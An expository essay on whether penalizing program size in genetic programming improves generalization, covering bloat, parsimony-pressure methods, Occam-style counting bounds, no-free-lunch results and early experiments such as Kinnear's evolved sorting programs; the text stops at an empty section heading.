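# Does penalizing program size make evolved programs generalize better?

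## How programs are evolved and how their size is penalized

Genetic programming (GP) finds computer programs by trial and selection. A user supplies examples of what a program should do, and a computer generates a few hundred random programs, then builds the next batch from parts of those that do best on the examples. John Koza gave the method its standard form in a 1992 book, and people have since used it to fit formulas to measurements, classify data and design circuits. Programs tend to grow longer during a run, so many users penalize length. They often expect this to produce programs that are not only smaller but also work better on inputs that weren't among the examples. Making programs smaller is mostly an engineering problem. The expectation that they will also work better is much less secure. It rests on Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two explanations that fit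 the facts. Some researchers make a similar argument about neural networks, holding that training settles on the simplest solution that fits the data.

### One generation

Silva's doctoral thesis, *Controlling Bloat* (2008), used a standard exercise of finding a formula that reproduces x⁴ + x³ + x² + x at 21 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. Each point and its desired output form a fitness case. GP usually stores a candidate formula as a tree in which every operation, variable and constant is a node, so x + x·x has five nodes. Researchers usually measure program size by counting nodes, or by counting instructions in systems that evolve lists of instructions instead of trees.

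In each generation, the computer runs every program in the population on every fitness case and adds up each program's errors to get its score. It then picks parents, most often by tournament selection, which means drawing a few programs at random for each parent and taking the one with the best score. Most children come from crossover, in which the computer copies two parents and replaces a random subtree in one copy with a random subtree from the other. A few come from mutation, which replaces a random subtree with newly generated code. The children become the new population, and the cycle repeats. Typical settings are at least 500 programs, ten to fifty generations, and crossover for about 90% of the children. At the end, the user takes the best program found.

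A tournament selects the program with the best score, regardless of the margin, so a size penalty has no effect unless it changes which program scores best.

This loop uses only the fitness cases, so finding out whether a program generalizes requires a held-out test, in which the user runs the finished program on inputs kept out of evolution. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, recommend splitting the data into three parts: one to score programs during evolution, a validation part to identify bad programs among the results, and a test part to estimate the error of the program the user finally picks. A program that does well on the fitness cases but worse on held-out inputs has overfitted, typically by fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern.

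Some GP experiments cannot include such a test. In another of Silva's exercises, the evolved program must report whether an even number of five bits are 1. There are only 32 possible inputs, so an experimenter who scores programs on all of them has none left to hold out.

### Bloat and introns

Programs usually have to grow at first, because the random initial programs are too small to do the job. Bloat is continued growth without a matching gain in fitness. Signs of it were already present in Koza's book, where most of the evolved programs contained code that had no effect on the results. Silva recounts that Koza routinely edited the final programs to remove this code. Two years later, Peter Angeline named such code introns, because it loosely resembles the stretches of DNA with that name.

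Introns are either inviable or unoptimized code. Inviable code cannot affect the output even if it is changed, such as the branch of an if-statement whose condition is never true, or a subtree that is multiplied by zero. Unoptimized code is used to compute the output but could be shorter. For example, in x + x·x + (y − y), adding the last term takes four nodes and doesn't change the output, but a mutation that turns one y into an x would change it.

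Researchers have argued about the cause of bloat since the early 1990s, and Silva lists six explanations, several of which overlap. One of the first was hitchhiking, in which introns spread because they sit next to useful code. Other explanations start from the fact that crossover usually damages programs, so a child that merely matches its parent's score does better than most of its siblings. Children often match their parent when the cut falls inside an intron, so programs with more introns leave more intact descendants. The removal-bias explanation adds that removing code is harmless only if the whole piece lies inside an inviable region, which keeps the piece small, while the piece that replaces it can be any size. A related explanation is that changes deep in a tree affect the output less, and only large trees have deep nodes.

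William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered an explanation that does not require introns. Many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so once improvements become rare, a search that moves among equally good programs will drift toward long ones. Poli and colleagues later proposed another explanation, called crossover bias. In this account, swapping subtrees leaves the population's average program size unchanged but produces many tiny programs. Selection discards these because they are useless on most problems, and the average size of the remaining programs rises.

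Protection alone does not explain the growth of trees well. Sean Luke marked the inviable code in evolving programs and barred crossover from cutting there, which removed any protection the code gave. The amount of inviable code fell, but the trees kept growing, now with unoptimized code. All six accounts involve selection by fitness. When several experimenters replaced it with random selection, the bloat disappeared.

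### Why bloat is not overfitting

None of these explanations involves held-out inputs, which suggests that bloat and overfitting are different problems. Two small examples confirm this. The nine-node formula x + x·x + (y − y) gives the same result as the five-node formula x + x·x on every input, so it generalizes exactly as well. Conversely, even a program of the smallest possible size can overfit. If the target is x·x and the only fitness cases are 0 and 1, the one-node program x gets both right, but given 2 it returns 2 instead of 4.

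Code growth that fits noise in the fitness cases does not meet the definition of bloat, because it improves the score on those cases.

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva concluded in *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* (2010) that eliminating bloat does not necessarily eliminate overfitting, or vice versa. Dabhi and Chaudhary accept this and call the two phenomena independent. But their survey is not quite consistent, because it also lists better generalization as an advantage of bloat control, on the ground that generalization tends to fall as size rises. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with GP to construct new variables for tables of data. It also links the two phenomena, defining bloat as growth without improvement and stating in the same sentence that it leads to overfitting.

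There is a reasonable argument that penalizing program size improves generalization. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) treats bloat as enlarging the set of programs under consideration, which may raise the risk of overfitting, and a size penalty as a way to keep that set small. This argument is related to theorems based on how few short programs exist. The practical evidence is weaker. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) reports that early attempts to control overfitting through program size had limited effectiveness in many cases, and describes a move toward measures of functional complexity, meaning how irregular a program's outputs are, regardless of code length.

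Total size is also a poor measure of how much of a program's code works. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, distinguish the tree that crossover and mutation act on from the part of it that determines the output. On five datasets, they found much smaller working programs inside large trees. The rest of a tree consists of introns, code that doesn't affect the output. Silva cites evidence that, when crossover is destructive, introns in the population lead to shorter working code, measured after the introns are removed. A penalty on all nodes may therefore mostly penalize introns.

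### Ways of penalizing size

Parsimony pressure is any rule that gives smaller programs a better chance of becoming parents. The simplest and most common form is a linear penalty:

score = errors + λ × size

The lowest score wins. The number λ, the parsimony coefficient, is the price of one node in errors.

Suppose program A makes 2 errors and has 20 nodes, while program B makes no errors and has 80 nodes. At λ = 0.02, A scores 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 and B scores 1.6, so B wins. At λ = 0.05, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so A wins. They tie at λ = 1/30, where the penalty for B's 60 extra nodes equals the penalty for A's 2 errors.

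This arithmetic doesn't show which program would do better on held-out inputs. B may have captured the real pattern or memorized the cases. A's two errors may be genuine failures or may come from noisy data points that a good program ought to miss. The exchange rate between errors and size is also arbitrary. If the user doubles the number of fitness cases and A fails at the same rate as before, A makes 4 errors and the tie moves to λ = 1/15. At λ = 0.05, B now wins with a score of 4 against A's 5.

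Choosing λ is the main difficulty with the method. If it is too low, the programs bloat anyway, and if it is too high, the run converges on tiny programs that do nothing useful. *SymboLLM-FE* tried six values from 0.005 to 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This is a sensible way to pick a penalty, but it could not show whether any penalty was better than none, because zero was not among the values tried. Minimum description length, another early variant, measures both the program and its errors in bits. This replaces the choice of λ with the choice of an encoding for the program, which determines how many bits each node adds.

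Other rules do without a fixed price:

| Rule | How it works | A (2 errors, 20 nodes) against B (0 errors, 80 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break (lexicographic) | Compare errors; compare sizes only if the errors are equal | B always wins |
| Tarpeian | Give a random share of the programs of above-average size the worst possible score, without running them | B wins, unless the random draw hits it |
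| Two-objective (Pareto) | Keep errors and size as separate goals; reject a program only if another is at least as good on both and better on one | Neither eliminates the other |
| Double tournament | Hold tournaments on size, then a tournament on errors among the winners, or the reverse | A wins if they meet in a size round, B if they meet in an errors round |
| Hard limit | Admit no program above a given size or depth | A limit of 60 nodes excludes B |

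The tie-break rule is the mildest of these penalties because it never sacrifices accuracy on the fitness cases to get a smaller program. It often applies when programs simply pass or fail each case, but rarely when errors are decimal numbers, because exact ties are then rare. The Tarpeian rule saves computing time by rejecting some big programs without running them, but Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that when the share rejected is large, it discards big programs however good they are.

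Hard limits can fill the population with programs close to the maximum size. In Koza's version, a copy of one of the parents replaces any child that breaks the limit. Large parents are the most likely to produce oversized children, so they get copied most. Silva also reports findings that size limits speed up growth early in a run. Silva instead proposes a limit that starts low and rises only when a program that breaks it is the best so far.

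Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, worked out how to calculate the coefficient during a run. Let *f* be fitness, with higher values now better, let ℓ be size, and let the penalized fitness be *f* − *c*ℓ. If programs have children in proportion to their fitness, then by Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology, the expected change in average size is proportional to the covariance between size and fitness. When the larger programs are the fitter ones, the average goes up. To hold it still, the covariance between size and *penalized* fitness has to be zero:

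Cov(ℓ, *f*) − *c* Var(ℓ) = 0, and so *c* = Cov(ℓ, *f*) / Var(ℓ)

The computer recalculates *c* in every generation. Suppose the population is just A and B, and A passes 8 of ten fitness cases while B passes all ten. The covariance is 30 and the variance of size is 900, so *c* is 1/30, the same value at which A and B tied before.

A variant of the method lets the user make average size follow almost any schedule, and Poli and McPhee used it to make size grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others. Poli did something similar for the Tarpeian rule in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (2010). These methods control only size. If the longer programs in a population are the less fit ones, *c* turns negative and the formula rewards length. Kronberger, Kommenda and Affenzeller used covariant parsimony pressure against overfitting in *Overfitting detection and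 adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011). They described it as primarily a tool against bloat and stated that their use of it assumed that controlling program length can reduce overfitting. They also needed a separate signal of when overfitting had begun, and used the correlation between programs' scores on the training data and on validation data.

Silva relies mostly on a comparison by Sean Luke and Liviu Panait to judge which rule works best. Silva concludes that double tournament is among the best methods available, that the Tarpeian rule has failed to beat some older and newer techniques, and that two-objective selection has given inconsistent results. In Silva's own experiments on four standard problems, the best fitness came from double tournament, Koza's plain depth limit and Silva's moving depth limit. Double tournament had an advantage because its settings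 were the best that earlier studies had found on those same problems. These comparisons ranked methods by fitness and size, so a high rank is not evidence of good results on held-out inputs.

### Three places to intervene

All these rules act during the search, changing which programs breed and therefore every later generation. The final program of a penalized run has a different ancestry from the one an unpenalized run would have produced, and may differ from it in much besides length. Silva cites studies in which a penalty sped up evolution but could also leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions.

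A user can instead leave the search unchanged and, at the end, choose the smallest program that makes no errors on the fitness cases. In the example, the user rejects A because it makes 2 errors, and chooses B unless another program with fewer than 80 nodes also makes no errors. This procedure doesn't change any program, so it helps only if, among programs that already pass, the shorter ones are more often right.

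Post-run simplification, as in Koza's editing, removes code from a finished program while keeping its results on the fitness cases the same. Banzhaf and Bakurov describe an automatic method that records every subtree's outputs on the fitness cases, finds subtrees with the same outputs, and replaces the larger ones with the smallest. Because the method compares outputs only on those cases, the shortened program can behave differently on other inputs, and experiments on held-out inputs are needed to tell whether it does better or worse. Editing a finished program cannot disturb the search, but Silva reports that removing redundant code during a run can make the population converge too early.

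The claim that parsimony helps can therefore mean at least three things, which need different evidence. The first is that a penalty makes programs smaller. This can be checked by counting nodes, and it is nearly certain with the covariant method. The second is that among programs that pass the fitness cases, short ones generalize more often than long ones. This correlation could hold even if length has no effect on generalization, for instance because easy problems yield programs that are both short and correct. The third is that shortening a program causes it to generalize. To test that, an experimenter has to shorten a program, leave everything else alone and run both versions on held-out inputs. Deleting y − y doesn't test the claim, because the output stays the same on every input. Only deletions that preserve the result on every fitness case but change the output on some other input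 could support it.

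## Why short programs might generalize: the counting theorem and its critics

A counting theorem gives a reason to expect a short program that passes its fitness cases to do well on held-out inputs. A bad program can pass a set of tests by luck, and the more programs a search can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one bad program will pass this way. There are few short programs, so this is less likely to happen when the search is limited to them. The theorem's critics accept the proof but dispute whether it supports Occam's razor.

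### The counting argument

Suppose every test has a right answer, and the tester draws inputs independently at random from the same source that will supply the program's later inputs. A program's error, ε, is the share of inputs from that source that it gets wrong. It passes one test with probability 1 − ε and *m* tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests.

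That is enough for a user who wrote one program and then tested it. But if a search has 1,000 programs to choose from, each wrong on 10% of inputs, about five of them will pass all 50 tests. With *N* programs, the chance that at least one with an error above ε passes all *m* tests is at most *N*e^(−εm), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

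GP has no fixed *N*, since programs can have any length. The solution is to allow long programs less of the risk. Write every program as a string of bits, in a code where no program's string is the beginning of another's. Coding theorists call this a prefix code, and if *L* is a program's length in bits, the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs in such a code is at most 1. Now let δ be the total risk of a wrong guarantee that the user will accept, say 5%, and allot each program a share of δ × 2^(−L). The shares add up to no more than δ. A program's chance of passing by luck equals its share when

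e^(−εm) = δ × 2^(−L), and so ε = (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every program of *L* bits that passes all *m* tests has an error of at most (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use the bound in this form. These are its values for δ = 0.05:

| Program length | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
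|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 31% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 200 bits | no guarantee | 14% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 bits | no guarantee | 70% | 7% |

"No guarantee" means that the formula gives a number above 100%.

Bits convert easily to nodes. If every operation takes a fixed number of arguments, listing each operation before its arguments shows where the program ends, so the list is already a prefix code. With ten different operations, variables and constants, each node takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The 40-bit program then has 12 nodes and the 200-bit program 60. Many GP runs use too few fitness cases for the bound to be any help. With 21 random tests, the number of fitness cases in Silva's formula-fitting exercise, the bound falls below 100% only for trees of seven nodes or fewer, and at seven nodes it is still 91%.

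In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved the original theorem, which shows that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also a method for learning to predict. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, prove a version that requires only that the rule's length grow more slowly than the number of examples. The weaker requirement matters for GP because finding the shortest program is often computationally hard, and an evolutionary search may find only much longer ones.

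Kearns and Vazirani describe such a rule as a compression of the data. Listing *m* yes-or-no answers takes *m* bits, and a shorter program that reproduces them captures some pattern in them. A table of all the examples also reproduces the answers, but it is longer than the list, and nobody would expect it to predict answers for new examples.

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, extends this to programs that make mistakes. It adds the bits needed to write the program to the bits needed to correct its errors, and selects the program with the lowest total. In the earlier example, program A has 20 nodes and makes 2 errors, while program B has 80 nodes and makes none. If there are 100 fitness cases and each node takes 3.3 bits, A takes 66 bits. Stating how many errors it makes and which cases they are takes another 19, for a total of 85. B's total is 272, far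 more than the 100 bits needed to list the answers, so MDL selects A. A long program is easier to justify with more data. With 2,000 fitness cases and the same error rate, A makes 40 errors and its total rises to 356 bits, while B's is 277, so MDL selects B.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound is only an upper limit on the error. A 200-bit program that passes 1,000 tests may be perfect, and the derivation doesn't imply that it has a higher error than a 40-bit program that also passes. Its limit is higher only because there are more programs of that length that could have passed by luck. Sterkenburg (2023) stresses in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that guarantees of this type describe how reliable a method is before the data are drawn. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the particular program the method returned is a good one.

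The bound also holds for every program in the code at once, so it can help with bloated programs. Suppose a 200-bit program passes 1,000 tests and a user finds a 40-bit program that gives the same output on every input. The 3% ceiling for the short program also applies to the long one, because their errors are identical. Removing the introns lets the user prove a tighter bound but doesn't change the predictions.

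When shortening does change the predictions, it can make them better or worse. Kearns and Vazirani give an example with rules such as "has *a* and *d* but not *b*", where a case must satisfy every condition. The standard learning method starts with all possible conditions and removes each one that a positive example violates. This produces the longest rule that fits the data, but the counting argument still applies. With 20 attributes there are only 3^20 possible rules, so about 500 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

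A second method then drops as many further conditions as it can while still classifying all the examples correctly. If only a few attributes matter, this greatly reduces the number of examples needed for the guarantee. But the shortened rule might accept cases it should reject, which the long rule never does because it still contains all the true conditions. The shortened rule can offset these errors only by wrongly rejecting fewer cases. Either rule could therefore be more accurate, even though the shortened rule has the better guarantee.

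These guarantees hold only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Yang and colleagues point out that two programs can fit the same data and have similar guarantees but disagree on inputs from a different source. For example, a formula evolved on numbers between −1 and 1 has no guarantee of accuracy at 2, however short it is.

### Two results for genetic programming

Amil, Bredeche and colleagues (2009), in *A Statistical Learning Perspective of Genetic Programming*, studied GP as the number of fitness cases grows without limit. They call a method universally consistent if its error converges to the lowest error any program could achieve, whatever the source of the data. This minimum may be above zero because the data may be noisy.

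Minimizing errors on the fitness cases does not ensure that a program will generalize. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the right answer is always 1. A program that stores all the fitness cases and answers 1 to stored inputs and 0 to all others will get every fitness case right. It will be wrong on practically every new input, no matter how many cases it stores.

To exclude such programs, Amil and colleagues measured how flexible a set of programs is. The VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a program matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. They proved that it is finite when the programs have limits on their length, running time and number of constants. They then sorted programs into levels by these limits and showed that GP is universally consistent if it minimizes

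error rate + √(32 *V* ln(e*s*) / *s*)

where *s* is the number of fitness cases and *V* bounds the VC dimension of the lowest level that contains the program. This is a theorem about the very long run. At *V* = 100, the penalty exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, until there are about 37,000 fitness cases.

A hard limit on size also gives convergence to the best error, provided the limit rises slowly enough with the number of fitness cases. But it doesn't keep programs small. For some data sources, the search returns larger and larger programs even though one from the lowest level is already as good as any. The same can happen when a user evolves programs at several levels and chooses the level that does best on a hold-out set or in cross-validation, which repeats the hold-out procedure on different parts of the data. Amil and colleagues got both convergence and small programs by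 combining a penalty with a limit that rises much more slowly. These theorems therefore show that a penalty has an advantage over a limit in keeping programs small, but they don't show that it gives better predictions.

The theorems assume that the data are independent random draws, that programs sort inputs into two classes, and that the search finds the program with the best penalized score, which no GP run is guaranteed to do. Amil and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the effect of noise but not the dynamics of the search.

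They also ran a small experiment in which the input was a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.4 the label was −1 three times out of four, above 0.6 it was +1 three times out of four, and in between the two labels were equally likely, so no program could have an error below 30%. They evolved populations of 1,000 trees for 200 generations, with 10 to 100 fitness cases and 100 runs for each combination of settings. All runs broke ties in favour of the smaller tree. Neither this nor a depth limit of 17 prevented bloat. With a moderate size penalty, the average error approached 30% as the number of cases grew. With a penalty ten times as strong, the error also approached 30%, and the trees were small. Overall, the penalized runs appeared to generalize better than the others. But the problem suits a penalty unusually well, since the labels are very noisy, the fitness cases are few and a single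 threshold is the best possible classifier.

Nomura, Hamano and Ono studied formulas that predict numbers and contain constants that the computer tunes to the data. In *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, they consider all trees with at most *s* nodes and a depth of at most *D*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula within these limits satisfies

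error on new inputs ≤ error on the fitness cases + C₁*RG*√(*s*/*m*) + C₂*B*√(ln *T* / *m*) + C₃√(ln(1/δ) / *m*)

The term with *T* accounts for choosing a tree structure. *T* is the number of tree structures within the limits, so this is the counting argument again, and ln *T* grows roughly in proportion to *s*. The term with *RG* accounts for fitting the constants. *R* limits how large the constants can be, and *G* is the most that a prediction can change per unit of change in them. *B* is the largest prediction any of the formulas can make. Quadrupling the node limit roughly doubles both terms, and then quadrupling the data reverses the increase. Depth limits hardly matter at the usual settings, because the number of tree shapes grows by a factor of up to 4cos²(π/(*D* + 2)) for each extra node, which is 3.89 for a depth of 17 and 4 for unlimited depth.

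The theorem assumes random data, a measure of error that stays between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does, and finite values of *B* and *G*. It doesn't specify the three constants C, so it doesn't give percentages like those in the table above. The paper describes it as a worst-case bound that may be loose in practice.

Nomura, Hamano and Ono interpret parsimony pressure as reducing the structure-selection term of the bound. That goes a little beyond the theorem, in which *s* is a size limit that the user sets before the run. Under an 80-node limit, this term is the same for a five-node formula as for an 80-node one. Dividing the failure probability among sizes, as the code-length bound does, would fix this while loosening the bound only slightly. The term for fitting constants doesn't always favour short formulas either. Their example of an unstable formula, exp(exp(c₁x)),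 has five nodes, while their more stable example, sin(c₂x) + c₃x, has eight.

### Few programs or simple programs

Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people confuse two versions of Occam's razor. The first is to prefer the simpler model because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to prefer the simpler of two models with the same training error because it is likely to have lower error on new data. Domingos disputed the second version and denied that the counting theorem proves it. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he argued that the theorem works for any sufficiently small set of models chosen before looking at the data, and gives "no guidance as to how to select" the set.

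Judea Pearl had noticed this by 1978. After deriving results that linked a model's simplicity to its credibility, he remarked that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with the same number of models would have given the same results.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Cosma Shalizi, 2010) uses a deliberately silly example to show that the counting argument can also apply to very long programs. Shalizi numbers all possible programs and admits only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime *p* no larger than the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, there are 168 such primes. If one of the admitted programs passes every test, the counting argument guarantees with 95% confidence that its error is at most 0.8%, compared with 3% for a 40-bit program. Nearly all of the admitted programs are extremely long. The program for *p* = 5 has a number 7,257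 bits long, and the number for *p* = 7 is about 2.3 million bits long.

Daniel Herrmann turned the same idea into a formal "Anti-Occam" result in 2020, with algorithms that choose from small sets of complex rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). According to Shalizi, they argue in part that the Anti-Occam algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi finds them well defined but dependent on how the rules are represented, a weakness the original Occam algorithms share.

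I think the objection succeeds against the claim that the theorem singles out simple programs, but there is an asymmetry it doesn't remove.

The number of programs below a given length is always limited, whereas most sets of long programs are enormous. Because the shares of risk must add up to no more than δ, only finitely many programs can have a share above any given size, so every sufficiently long program must get a tiny one. A guarantee that covers all programs therefore requires some bias against extreme length, but the user can rank shorter programs in any order.

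The counting theorem can't be applied to just the programs that a run tried, because which programs breed depends on the fitness cases, and so the list of programs depends on the data. A run with 500 programs in each of 50 generations tries 25,000. If the user had listed those programs in advance, passing 1,000 tests would guarantee an error of at most 1.3% for a program of any length. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos proposed estimating a rule's error from the search steps that led to it, and reported that two versions of this method made a rule learner significantly more accurate. The same rule then has a different expected error depending on how the search found it, which is odd, but Domingos accepts it.

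### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language, which the user of GP picks by choosing the operations. In the earlier task of reporting whether an even number of five bits are 1, a tree of ten nodes is enough if the operations include "exclusive or" and "not". With only "and", "or" and their negations, a direct translation takes 55 nodes. Both trees give the same answers on all 32 inputs, so they generalize equally well despite their different lengths.

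This is a general problem. Sterkenburg notes that for any rule that is short in one language, someone can design another language in which it is long. The reverse is true of Shalizi's monstrous programs, which are long in one language but take only eight bits each in another that refers to them by their place on the list of primes.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If two languages are universal, meaning they can express any computation, each can express an interpreter for the other. An object's shortest program in one language is therefore at most *c* bits longer than its shortest program in the other, where *c* is the length of the interpreter. Because *c* is the same for every object, it hardly matters for very large ones.

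But *c* has no upper limit across all pairs of languages, and changing languages can add up to *c* ln 2 / *m* to the Occam bound, where *m* is the number of tests. For an interpreter of 1,000 bits, that is 0.07 percentage points with a million tests and 69 points with a thousand. Most GP experiments are much closer to the second case. The theorem doesn't apply to many of them, because trees built from arithmetic operations have no loops and can't run an interpreter.

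Using a richer language weakens the guarantee only modestly. Yang and colleagues calculate that replacing a specialized set of models with one a million times as large adds only about 20 bits, which raises the error bound by 1.4 percentage points at 1,000 tests. So a user needn't find the perfect set of operations to get a useful guarantee, as long as the right program remains fairly short. But the user has to choose the language before seeing the data. Adding an operation afterward because it shortens a passing program invalidates the bound.

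In a second paper with the same main title, subtitled "Regularization", Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. They first present this bound as a justification of Occam's razor, but then conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses" and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the data.

### Larger trees with better predictions

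Geoffrey Webb (1996) challenged Occam's razor experimentally in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. He took decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests, and made them larger without changing how they classified any of the training data. On average, over a variety of common learning tasks, the larger trees were more accurate on new cases.

Webb called the procedure grafting. It assumes that similar objects probably belong to the same class. Suppose a branch of the tree assigns all values from 0 to 5 to class A, but its training examples all lie between 0 and 3. If the nearest examples above 5 belong to class B, a value of 4.9 probably does too. Grafting can add a question that sends the top of the range to class B. This makes the tree bigger but doesn't change its training performance, because no training example lies in that part of the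 range.

Webb changed the size of a model, held its training results fixed and measured its accuracy on new data, which is close to what a test of causation needs. Webb later explained in *Decision tree grafting* that holding training results fixed was meant to show as clearly as possible that a less complex classifier isn't more accurate, other things being equal. The experiment refutes the claim that adding to a model always reduces its accuracy on new data when the training results stay the same.

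The grafting result doesn't refute the Occam bound, which allows large trees to be accurate, or show that size itself helps. Grafting adds questions to empty regions only where nearby data support them, so it doesn't test the effect of adding random questions there. Webb later attributed the benefit to reduced variance, similar to the effect of bagging, which averages many models trained on resampled data. That would explain the gain even if complexity has no general advantage.

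Webb also denied that the results count against pruning, which removes branches when statistical estimates suggest that this won't increase the error. On eight of the thirteen datasets, grafting onto pruned trees gave higher average accuracy than grafting onto unpruned ones. This is weak evidence for combining the two, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in thirteen tosses about 29% of the time. But it fits the view that adding and removing parts can both help when the data support it. Webb concluded that people have good practical reasons, such as ease of understanding, to prefer simple models but should not expect them to predict better, which is close to the first of Domingos's razors.

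An earlier study, Murphy and Pazzani's *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), suggests why such experiments can come out either way. Murphy and Pazzani built every decision tree that fitted a given set of training data, so their comparison of size and accuracy didn't depend on which trees a search method happened to find. As Webb recounts, on several artificial tasks the smallest trees were less accurate than slightly larger ones. Further experiments showed that preferring small trees worked well when a simple tree best described the target, while preferring complex trees worked well when it didn't.

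### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, generalize this finding. For example, a program that takes three bits and returns one has eight possible inputs. If it has passed tests on five of them, there are eight possibilities for the right answers on the other three. Averaged over those eight possibilities, any program gets exactly half of the remaining answers right, whatever its length. Domingos used theorems of this kind to argue that for every domain where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate.

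The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with the Occam bound, which holds for every source of data, because in most of the worlds that the no-free-lunch average includes, no short program passes the tests. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 different inputs, and programs of up to 40 bits can reproduce at most 2^40 of them. If the labels were random, the chance that any such program would fit them all is at most 1 in 2^960, so when one does fit, the data almost certainly contain a pattern. The Occam bound gives a guarantee about short programs that fit, but it doesn't guarantee that any will.

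Sterkenburg uses this distinction to defend the razor. No learning method works in every situation, so a justification has to be relative to the set of models the user is prepared to consider. Relative to that set, simplicity helps if it means a low VC dimension. A lower VC dimension reduces the data needed for the same guarantee, and an infinite one rules out any guarantee of this kind. Users who want a reliable method therefore have a reason to express what they already know as a small, inflexible set of models. Their knowledge also limits how small the set can be, because a set that is too small may not contain a good model.

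The defence avoids the problem of language because the VC dimension doesn't depend on how the models are written. But the VC dimension applies to sets of models, not individual programs, and it can disagree with ordinary ideas of simplicity. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because varying α can match any pattern of labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

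Sterkenburg's second paper extends the argument to penalties by defending structural risk minimization. This method arranges sets of models in a sequence and adds a penalty to the training error that is larger for more flexible sets. GP with a size penalty could be a version of this, with one set for each size, if the user scaled the penalty correctly. Sterkenburg argues that the penalty is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe the world is simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. For example, with 100 nested sets whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, the margin of error is a little over half of what it would be without a penalty if the best model is in the 25th set, and about 2% larger if the best model is only in the last set.

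That is a good reason to use some ordering, but the theory doesn't determine which one. Sterkenburg accepts that ordering models differently would produce equally valid guarantees that favour different models. A GP user who orders programs by node count assumes that good programs for the task are short in the chosen language.

Sterkenburg also acknowledges that when data are plentiful, a separate validation set may be preferable to a penalty. The counting argument shows how large the difference can be. If a user with 2,000 examples evolves on all of them and finds a 40-bit program that makes no errors, the Occam bound on its error is 1.5%. If the user instead evolves on 1,000, picks one program and finds that it makes no errors on the other 1,000, the bound is 0.3% whatever the program's length, because only one program has to be counted. If the user tries 100 candidates on the held-out examples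 and keeps one that makes no errors, the bound is just under 0.8%.

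## The first experiments: sorting programs, evolved networks and data mining

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues point out in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* that researchers in GP's early years usually reported results on the data they had used to score programs. A handful of studies in the 1990s also tested evolved programs on new inputs. Most of their results favoured penalizing size, but the studies used very different tasks and comparisons, and only some of those comparisons can isolate the effect of a penalty.

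### Evolving a sort

Kinnear (1993) evolved programs to sort lists of numbers. Sorting is a good task for studying generalization because a correct program sorts every list, and an experimenter can generate as many new lists as they need.

O’Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014), in *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, describe the set-up. Kinnear's programs could read the length of the list, compare elements, swap neighbours, add or subtract one, branch on a condition and repeat a step a limited number of times. The score depended on inversions, which are pairs of elements in the wrong order. The list 3, 1, 2 has two, because 3 comes before both 1 and 2. Kinnear counted the inversions left after a program had run, added a penalty if the program had made the list more disordered than before, and added a charge that rose linearly with program size:

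score = inversions left + penalty for added disorder + λ × size

Following Koza, Kinnear then converted scores like this into a fitness of 1/(1 + score), so that better programs had higher values.

Kinnear reported that, among the programs that succeeded on the fitness cases, the smaller ones were more general. When Kinnear added the size term to the fitness measure, evolution produced programs that were both smaller and more general, and Kinnear called the gain in generality dramatic. According to William Langdon's bibliography notes on Kinnear, David White reproduced the work without trouble in 2009. The notes also mention "various fiddling" to balance the size parameters, so the result applies to a tuned penalty, and a single untuned value may do worse.

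### Why sorting suits a penalty

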